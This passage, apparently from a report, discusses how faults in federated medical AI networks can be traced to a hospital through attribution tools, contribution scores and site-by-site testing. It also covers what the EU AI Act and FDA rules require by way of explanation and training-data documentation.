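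The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues also blocks accidental disclosure. If a participant drops out, the others give the server pieces of the leftover secret numbers so it can cancel them. With those numbers, the server could unmask the missing update if it arrived late. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own, and the others will release the pieces of only one of its two masks.

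Hospitals could change that rule for audits. Their agreement might allow a majority to release the pieces of both masks for a hospital under investigation, so that an auditor could unmask its stored updates. This would weaken the promise to each hospital, since its partners could vote to expose its updates. In a very small network, the partners can already work out a hospital's update by cooperating. A and B can together subtract their own contributions, 0.30 and 0.06, from the total to get C's. In a network of 20, the other 19 would all have to cooperate.

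A compromise is to let the server see totals for small groups of hospitals. For example, nine hospitals could be arranged in a three-by-three grid, with one total for each row and each column. If the networks built from the second row and the third column both miss small collapses, the source is probably the hospital where they cross. But this weakens privacy, because each hospital is hidden among three instead of nine. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of FedGT, an existing method that tests groups of sites.

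### Following one prediction back to a hospital

The tool presented by Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, estimates which site did most to produce a particular output. It relies on the fact that every shared weight is a sum with a separate part from each site. The server does the following:

1. It runs the X-ray through the shared network and records the numbers that reach each unit.
2. It computes how strongly each unit's output affects the prediction, using the same calculus as in training.
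3. It divides each unit's total among the hospitals. If the weight of 0.32 multiplies an input of 2, the result is 0.64, of which 0.60 comes from A, 0.12 from B and −0.08 from C.
4. It multiplies each hospital's part by the unit's effect and adds up the results over all units, counting later layers more heavily.

The score for hospital k is

T_k = Σ β_j × c_j × p_k × (w_k · z_j)

The sum runs over the units j. z_j is the list of inputs to unit j, w_k is hospital k's weights for that unit, p_k is the hospital's share of the patients, c_j is the unit's effect on the prediction and β_j is the extra importance of later layers. The tool then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the network had only this unit, with an effect of 1.5, the scores would be 0.90, 0.18 and −0.12, and the shares would be 54% for A, 26% for B and 20% for C.

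Gill and colleagues report that the tool picked a responsible site about 99% of the time across six datasets, including colon tissue samples and abdominal CT scans. For correct predictions, they counted a choice as right if the top-ranked site had any training cases with the predicted label. This test is lenient because if eight of ten sites have such cases, a random choice is right 80% of the time.

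Their test with a planted fault is more informative. They simulated ten sites and mislabelled data at one of them, for example by labelling the tissue around a cancer as fat. The table shows how often TraceFL and an older tool, FedDebug, identified that site. A lower α means the sites' data differ more.

| Data | α | FedDebug | TraceFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | 0.7 | 54.7% | 100% |
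| Colon tissue | 1.0 | 68.7% | 100% |
| Abdominal CT | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Abdominal CT | 0.7 | 21.5% | 100% |
| Abdominal CT | 1.0 | 44.4% | 100% |

FedDebug looks for the site whose network behaves least like the others. It never found the faulty site when the data were most uneven, probably because fault-free sites with unusual patients also looked like outliers.

TraceFL avoids this problem but would probably fail on the missed collapses. The network's wrong answer in those cases is "normal", and all three hospitals have thousands of correctly labelled normal X-rays that push the network towards it. TraceFL would probably name A, which has the most patients. It also divides credit only among the hospitals in the latest round, so it would credit those hospitals with what the network learned from C in earlier rounds.

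In a test on text, adding noise for differential privacy did not reduce TraceFL's accuracy. But the tool needs each site's weights, so it cannot work when secure aggregation hides them. It is also designed only for networks that classify cases, not for those that outline tumours or write reports.

### Testing the model at every hospital

Site-by-site testing needs only the finished model, so secure aggregation does not interfere with it. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system for such testing. According to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), the organisers of a test package the data preparation, reference models and accuracy measures as containers, software bundles that run the same way on any computer. Each hospital then runs them on its own patients' data. MedPerf does not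 train models, so a network would use it alongside its training software.

*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict nine complications of surgery at two University of Florida hospitals. Gainesville supplied 51,953 operations for training and Jacksonville 18,502. About 14% of Gainesville's patients were African American, compared with 35% of Jacksonville's. In separate tests, the model used information from before surgery to predict wound complications with an AUC of about 0.8 at Gainesville and 0.71 at Jacksonville.

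In predicting long stays in intensive care, the federated model did slightly better than one trained on pooled data at Gainesville (0.90 against 0.89) and slightly worse at Jacksonville (0.87 against 0.89). An average over both hospitals would have hidden the worse result at Jacksonville, the smaller of the two. Ren and colleagues could make this comparison because one repository held both hospitals' records, which is rarely true of hospitals that need federated training. They also planned separate analyses by sex, race, age and type of surgery, which any hospital could run on its own patients.

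An auditor would also need to know how each site prepared its data. In the federated version, each hospital filled in missing measurements with its own median, so the same missing measurement could get a different value in Gainesville than in Jacksonville.

Testing a model at each hospital shows where it does badly, but the fault may have begun at another hospital. C's test images are mislabelled in the same way as its training images, so a network that calls small collapses normal will look accurate at C and inaccurate at A. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would investigate A first.

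The hospitals could do better by exchanging the networks that each trained alone. A's network would flag many X-rays that C had labeled as showing no collapse. C's staff could read those first, and many would turn out to show small collapses. This is the most direct way to find the bad labels, but it requires A to share the weights that secure aggregation was supposed to hide. The hospitals could limit this to a single exchange during an investigation.

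### Scoring each hospital's contribution

Another approach scores each hospital by how much it improves the shared model, so a faulty one should score lowest. Suppose the shared model has an AUC of 0.70 on a common set of test patients before a round of training. The table shows the AUC after adding different combinations of the hospitals' updates.

| Updates added | AUC |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.76 |
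| B only | 0.74 |
| C only | 0.69 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.75 |
| B and C | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.78 |

The simplest score, *leave-one-out*, is the AUC with all three updates minus the AUC without one hospital's update. It is 0.05 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.02 for C. Shapley values can divide the total AUC gain of 0.08 among the hospitals, just as they divide a prediction among its inputs. They are 0.057 for A, 0.037 for B and −0.013 for C. C's score is negative under both methods, which means its update lowered the AUC.

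Under secure aggregation the server cannot test these combinations. C can still subtract its own update from the total and calculate its own leave-one-out score, but then the hospital under suspicion is marking its own work. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues designed a score called Everybody-Else to avoid this. Each hospital reports how much the others are worth, by adding the gain when all the others join it to the gain that the others make without it. A reports (0.78 − 0.76) + (0.73 − 0.70) = 0.05. B reports 0.09 and C reports 0.19. A hospital's score is the sum of the other hospitals' reports, which gives A 0.28, B 0.24 and C 0.14. (The real score is also rescaled, which does not change the order.)

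C correctly ranks last, but its score is positive even though its update made the network worse. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept that the method can reward a site that contributes nothing, in return for preventing sites from reporting their own scores. Sites can still cheat indirectly by lowering other sites' scores. If C reported 0.05 instead of 0.19, A's score would fall to 0.14 and B's to 0.10, and C would tie for first. To address this, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest using the median of the reports or screening out odd ones. Neither would help much with three hospitals, because each score depends on only two reports.

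The method did well in simulations. Nine sites give 512 possible combinations of updates, but secure aggregation allows only 20 of them to be tested. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared the scores with Shapley values from retraining the model on every combination, using images of skin lesions, brain scans and tissue samples. The leave-one-out rankings had correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with the Shapley rankings, and the Everybody-Else rankings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97.

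They also flipped the labels at one site. In ten runs on images of skin lesions and ten on everyday photographs, the new scores ranked that site last almost as often as a method that needs to see every update did. But the other sites all had similar data, so the faulty site was the only unusual one, which would seldom be the case among hospitals.

All these scores depend on a shared set of test patients that represents everyone the model will serve. If that set contains few small collapses, C's score will look normal. In *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2022), each organisation contributes its own test cases, so C's mistake would also enter the test set.

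The scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the hospitals' data. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) found that individual sites' round-by-round scores were unstable across common averaging rules, and called them potentially unfit for real-world use. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that randomness in training makes the scores uncertain and that tampered data can distort them. A low score is therefore a reason to ask C to check its labels, but not enough to expel it or cut its payment.

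### A shared ledger in place of a server

*Swarm learning* removes the central server. Hospitals train locally and send their updates to one another. At set intervals, the software chooses one hospital as temporary leader to merge the updates and send the new model to everyone. The hospitals record these steps on a shared *blockchain*, a ledger that each participant holds a copy of and nobody can alter unnoticed. Bak and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which classifiers for COVID-19, tuberculosis and leukaemia trained this way did better than those trained at single sites.

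The ledger records which hospitals took part, when each submitted an update and whether it followed the agreed procedure. This could settle some disputes, such as whether C took part in the round after which the misses began. But Bak and colleagues point out that the record doesn't show the quality of the update or of the data behind it. C's entry would look the same whether or not its staff had labelled the small collapses correctly. The ledger also doesn't determine who must investigate a harmful error or who can exclude a hospital.

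They want networks to agree on label standards, checks at each hospital and clear responsibilities before training begins. All but one of them work on a swarm learning project, which makes their caution about the ledger more persuasive. They do claim some advantages for swarm learning, including that hospitals must agree on a data standard before training. That would help only if the standard covered the point in dispute, such as how small a collapse has to be before it counts as normal.

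Removing the server can also make tracing harder. A central server could store every hospital's updates in one place, but in a swarm the updates go to a leader that changes over time. An auditor who wanted to leave out C's updates would need each leader to have kept them.

### What working networks report

Few federated models have reached patients. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) cites a review in which only 5.2% of 612 healthcare studies, about 32, involved real-world clinical applications. Routine use may be even rarer, since a study can involve real hospitals without any doctor acting on the model's predictions. EXAM's developers, for example, restricted it to research.

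Peltonen and Chomutare describe a network of nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia that ran from 2022 to 2025. It aimed to train language models to find mentions of medical implants and harmful drug reactions in patients' notes. The researchers found that keeping data local multiplied the work because each site needed people who could run, debug and check the software. Configuring the firewalls alone took weeks. Tracing a fault in such a network would depend on having someone at the suspect hospital with the time and skill to look for it.

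They do not describe any dispute over a hospital's data, or how the network would have settled one. They do report a more basic problem. Workshops before the project showed that clinicians, lawyers and computer scientists had no shared meaning for "data quality". The partners spent months writing a code of conduct, partly to agree on what they meant. Without such an agreement, C could reasonably reply that its labels followed its own department's standard.

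Peltonen and Chomutare point to EHDEN, a European network that has converted more than 210 data sources in 30 countries to a common format, so researchers can run the same query at every site and compare the results. A common format would make it easier to notice that hospital C recorded fewer collapsed lungs than similar hospitals, though it would not correct C's labels.

They also propose membership tiers, so that hospitals with less expertise or equipment can take on smaller roles with support from the others. A well-staffed partner could then guide audits at a small hospital. But the largest hospitals could end up judging the smallest, which often have the most unusual patients.

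*A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) draws on a prototype network funded by the US National Cancer Institute. It recommends rating each project's data and model as high or low risk and choosing checks to match. A project that uses genetic data and a large language model to support clinical decisions is high-risk for both data and model. One that uses anonymised records and a set of decision trees for research is low-risk for both and gets a quick review. Bottomly and colleagues offer the scheme as an illustration and have not validated it. Two of the seven authors work for NVIDIA, which makes the federated learning software the paper uses as its example.

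For high-risk projects, hospitals would check before training whether the method performs consistently on every site's data, treats groups of patients fairly, memorises individual records or is open to attack. They would run similar checks on the finished model. The consistency check might expose the fault in hospital C's labels, if someone investigated why performance differed between hospitals.

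The records they would keep include descriptions of the model, the notebooks staff used to run the checks, the qualifications of people in key roles, and the files that set each person's permissions and the privacy protections. These would help an auditor establish who could change the code and how much noise the network added. To find C's mistake, she would also need a record of who labelled the images and by what standard, which the list does not include.

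Projects with high-risk data and a high-risk model must also use differential privacy, encryption that lets the server average updates without reading them, or both. In NVIDIA's tests, the encryption made training take 20% longer and the messages 15 times larger. The server could still leave out hospital C's update when adding up the encrypted updates, and the other hospitals could decrypt the result and test it. But the server could not run TraceFL, which has to read each hospital's weights. There may therefore be fewer ways to trace a fault in the projects where an undetected one could do patients the most harm.

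Bottomly and colleagues also describe a conflict over who may run new code at a hospital. The team that leads the project may need to change its code quickly, but the other hospitals' administrators may see outside code as a threat to their systems and records. If they forbid it, the team has to wait for them to make the change themselves. Likewise, an auditor who wanted to search C's images for small collapses labeled "normal" would need C's administrator to allow her program or write one, unless the hospitals had agreed on a right of inspection when they set up the network.

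## What laws and regulators require to be explained and documented

The law partly determines whether hospital C must let an auditor search its X-rays. European and American rules separate three duties that people often conflate when they argue about opaque models. A hospital may have to explain a decision to a patient, a developer may have to inform the clinicians who use its model, and the developer may also have to document the model's training data.

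| Duty | Who owes it to whom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision | Hospital to patient | AI Act, Article 86; data protection law (GDPR) | No counterpart in the device rules |
| Inform the user | Developer to hospital and clinicians | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | FDA guidance on decision support; rules for record software |
| Document the training data | Developer to regulator or assessor | AI Act, Article 10 | FDA review of devices |

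### When the European rules start

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical program can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as sorting emergency patients, and Annex I lists product laws, including the medical device regulations. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that a program is high-risk under Annex I if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that an outside body has to assess before sale. Most of the image-reading networks in earlier sections would probably fall under Annex I.

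These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Selling one copy before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model. The regulation does not address whether training a federated network for another 50 rounds after the deadline counts as a significant design change.

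The rules for medical devices in 2028 are also uncertain. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device regulations that would exempt AI devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reported that negotiators rejected this in May 2026 and kept devices within the Act's full scope. But the device reform is still going through Parliament, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the health committee largely kept the Commission's text. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full vote will be in December 2026. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where device law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit how the AI Act's articles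 on data, transparency and human oversight apply to those products.

### Explaining a decision to a patient

Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a person can ask a hospital or other user of a system to explain a decision it made on the basis of the system's output. The system must be on the Annex III list, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The hospital, not the developer, must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

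Being a medical device is therefore not enough to bring a system under Article 86. Annex III lists systems for triage of emergency patients, so a patient sent home partly because of a score like EXAM's could probably ask for an explanation. A woman whose doctor quotes her a 73% risk of breast cancer probably couldn't, because estimating risk is not on the list. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for services such as healthcare. According to the European Commission, a program that invites people to screening is high-risk if it also judges whether they are eligible, but not if it only identifies people who need preventive care. By the same logic, the readmission score might be covered if a public health service used it to decide who qualified for nurses' visits. This is close to the exception Babic and colleagues made for rationing, though they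 wanted an interpretable model and Article 86 requires only an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, but the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. A hospital could argue that until then no systems count as high-risk, so no one can request an explanation under Article 86.

A hospital can use a black-box model and still meet Article 86 if the doctor had her own reasons for the decision. She can tell the patient that his oxygen was normal, that he could walk without getting breathless, and that a low score supported sending him home. If the score was the main reason, it is less clear what would count as a meaningful explanation. Federated training makes little difference, since the hospital has the patient's record and knows how its staff used the score.

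An older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court interpreted those words in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand the decision and challenge it.

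The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. It did not accept a complex formula or a description of every computing step as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that objects that the answer would reveal a trade secret has to take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

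A hospital could give that kind of answer for the two-input readmission model. The man's predicted risk was 82%. It would have been 50% if he had the same admissions but lived with family, and 30% if he lived alone but had no admissions. This takes only two more runs of the model, so it works however opaque the model is. It also needs no reference patients, so a hospital in a federated network can do it alone, unlike calculating Shapley values based on every hospital's patients.

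The method works much less well for scans. A patient can understand "if you had one admission instead of three" but not "if these 4,000 pixels had been darker." Even with records, a network with 20 inputs has many possible changes, and the hospital chooses which ones to report, so it could pick those that make its decision look good.

The GDPR right also covers only decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. An earlier ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA widened its scope. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score counts as a decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter or end a contract. If a court applied the same reasoning to hospitals, patients would be owed an explanation where doctors nearly always defer to the score, but not where doctors weigh it against other evidence.

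Article 86 covers part of this gap because it can apply to decisions that weren't fully automated. It still doesn't cover the woman with the 73% risk if her doctor considered the figure carefully, as a good doctor would. She may have rights under national medical law to hear why her doctor recommends a treatment, but neither of these provisions requires anyone to tell her why the model produced 73%.

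### Informing the clinician

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Developers must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable". They must provide information about its performance for particular groups of patients and about its training data only "when appropriate".

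How demanding this duty is depends on what it means to interpret an output. It could mean knowing what an 82% risk stands for, how often such figures have been right and for whom, in which case a developer can meet the duty for any well-tested black box. If it also means knowing why a particular patient got 82%, only an interpretable model clearly meets it, and a post-hoc explanation may be wrong. The words "where applicable" favour the easier reading, because they would be odd in a law that required an explanation from every system. A federated developer can supply the performance figures by having each hospital test the finished model on its own patients.

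*Article 14* requires the developer to enable the people who supervise the system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Noticing unexpected behavior is the hardest of these with a black box. A display can meet the legal requirement without helping a doctor catch an error. In Jabbour's study, clinicians saw heatmaps that correctly showed the model relying on the wrong part of the X-ray, but most of the harm from the biased model remained.

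A warning about automation bias might have helped those clinicians, but the experiment did not test one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether a legal requirement to be aware of the bias is enough when its causes include system design and working conditions. The European Union has loosened a related duty. Hospitals that use AI must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding in any individual.

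American law uses the clinician's understanding for a different purpose, to decide which software the FDA regulates at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The agency's current reading is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* set out the four conditions. The software must:

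1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal, such as the trace from a monitor;
2. display, analyse or print medical information;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays or mammograms fails the first condition, however interpretable it is, so a prototype network that shows the radiologist a matching lump is a device, just as Mirai is. For software that works from records, the fourth condition could favour interpretable models. A doctor can review the basis of a points rule by adding up the points. With an opaque readmission model, she can review the inputs and the test results but not how the inputs led to a prediction of 82%.

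The FDA's advice on the fourth condition may be easier to follow than its wording suggests. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A developer could write all of this for a black box, because most of it describes the product rather than the individual patient. If the FDA accepts such an account as the "basis" of a recommendation, opacity would not rule out the exemption. A developer using federated training could write the same account with counts from the hospitals.

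Under the January 2026 revision, the FDA will also ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports. Showing doctors a list of options instead may not make them think harder, since Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists followed wrong answers more often when they saw a list. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and are more troubled that the FDA made them without first asking for public comment. Cooley calls the changes incremental.

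In the United States, software that fails the four conditions is regulated as a device, and its developer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. Letting doctors review the software's reasoning can therefore spare a developer from device regulation, but software that doesn't allow this can still be sold.

Another rule covers the health record software in which many predictions appear. From January 2025 the federal health department required vendors of certified record software to let users see 31 kinds of information, in plain language, about the predictive tools they supplied. These included who was in the training data, how well those people represented the tool's intended patients, and whether anyone had tested the tool on outside data. The rule did not require reasons for individual predictions, so vendors could comply even if a tool was a black box. In December 2025 the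 department proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package known as HTI-5.

### Describing data the developer has never seen

*Article 10* of the AI Act is the hardest provision for a federated developer to meet. It requires practices for managing training, validation and testing data, and lists what those practices must cover. The table applies the list to a network like EXAM's.

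| What the practices must cover | What a federated developer can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from, and why hospitals first collected them | Ask each hospital | Check the answers against the files |
| Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Set a common standard and have each hospital record who labelled the cases | Reread doubtful labels |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | State that oxygen received stands for oxygen needed | Look for patients in whom the two differed |
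| Amount and suitability | Add up counts from every hospital | Notice an unsuitable group that nobody thought to count |
| Possible biases | Have each hospital test by sex, age, race and scanner | Compare different hospitals' images side by side |
| Gaps | Record which measurements are missing and how it filled them | Find out from the files why they are missing |

A federated developer can therefore write an entry under every heading, but has to rely on what the hospitals report. Suppose hospital C truthfully reports that experienced radiologists labelled its X-rays according to the department's standard. X-rays showing small collapsed lungs would still be labelled "normal", and these labels would be wrong even though the file was complete.

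Article 10 also requires the data to fit the system's purpose, represent its intended patients well enough, and be, "to the best extent possible", correct and complete. Developers may combine datasets to meet the requirement for representativeness, so it poses no special problem for federated training. The EXAM network could still meet it with one site that had almost only mild cases, if the other 19 supplied enough severe ones.

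Article 10 requires training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible," but it is unclear whether that means possible for a developer who cannot see the records or for someone who can open the files. The first reading lowers the standard for federated training, and a federated network could use privacy as an excuse for bad labels. The second requires the developer to arrange for someone to check the files at every hospital. This reading seems to fit better with a law meant to protect patients, because a wrong label harms them wherever it is stored. It is also workable, because Article 10 regulates how people manage the data and does not require the developer's own staff to do the checking.

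A separate provision of the Act makes it difficult to keep the data closed to all outsiders. Before a high-risk medical device goes on sale, a *notified body*, an independent organisation that certifies products, usually has to assess it. The European Union confirmed in its 2026 amendments that point 4.3 of the Act's Annex VII applies to these assessments. Under that point, the notified body must get full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its work, through remote tools if appropriate.

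This conflicts with Hatherley and colleagues' definition of federation opacity, which assumes that nobody can access the whole dataset. Hospitals could comply without pooling data by letting the assessor log in to each of their systems. She could then open A's and C's X-rays side by side and see, as no one in the network otherwise can, that a small collapse labelled as disease at A counted as normal at C. But any hospital that refused her access could hold up approval for all of them, and patients' consent or national privacy law may not allow an outsider to see the files.

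The Act's rules on bias testing suit federated networks better. Under the new Article 4a, developers may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data, such as race, to find and correct bias. One condition is that no other party receives or accesses those data. A hospital that tests the shared model separately for each racial group among its own patients and sends back only the accuracy figures would easily meet this condition. Two hospitals that wanted to exchange images labelled with patients' race would need another legal basis.

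American regulators ask for much the same information about training data, but with less legal force. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled devices describe where their data came from, who the patients were, how experts established the correct answers and how well the device works for different groups. A developer using federated training could provide most of this from reports from the participating sites. Such guidance does not bind developers, but ignoring it can make it harder to get a device through review.

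A contract is probably the most practical tool for a European network. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system and the third parties that supply its components or processes to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. A hospital that trains a model locally and returns the weights is arguably such a supplier, and a network would be wise to assume that it is. The contract could oblige C to follow a common definition of a collapsed lung, let an assessor log in, and keep its training files after it leaves. If C refuses to sign, the others can leave it out before the first round, which is much easier than retraining the model without it after patients have been harmed.
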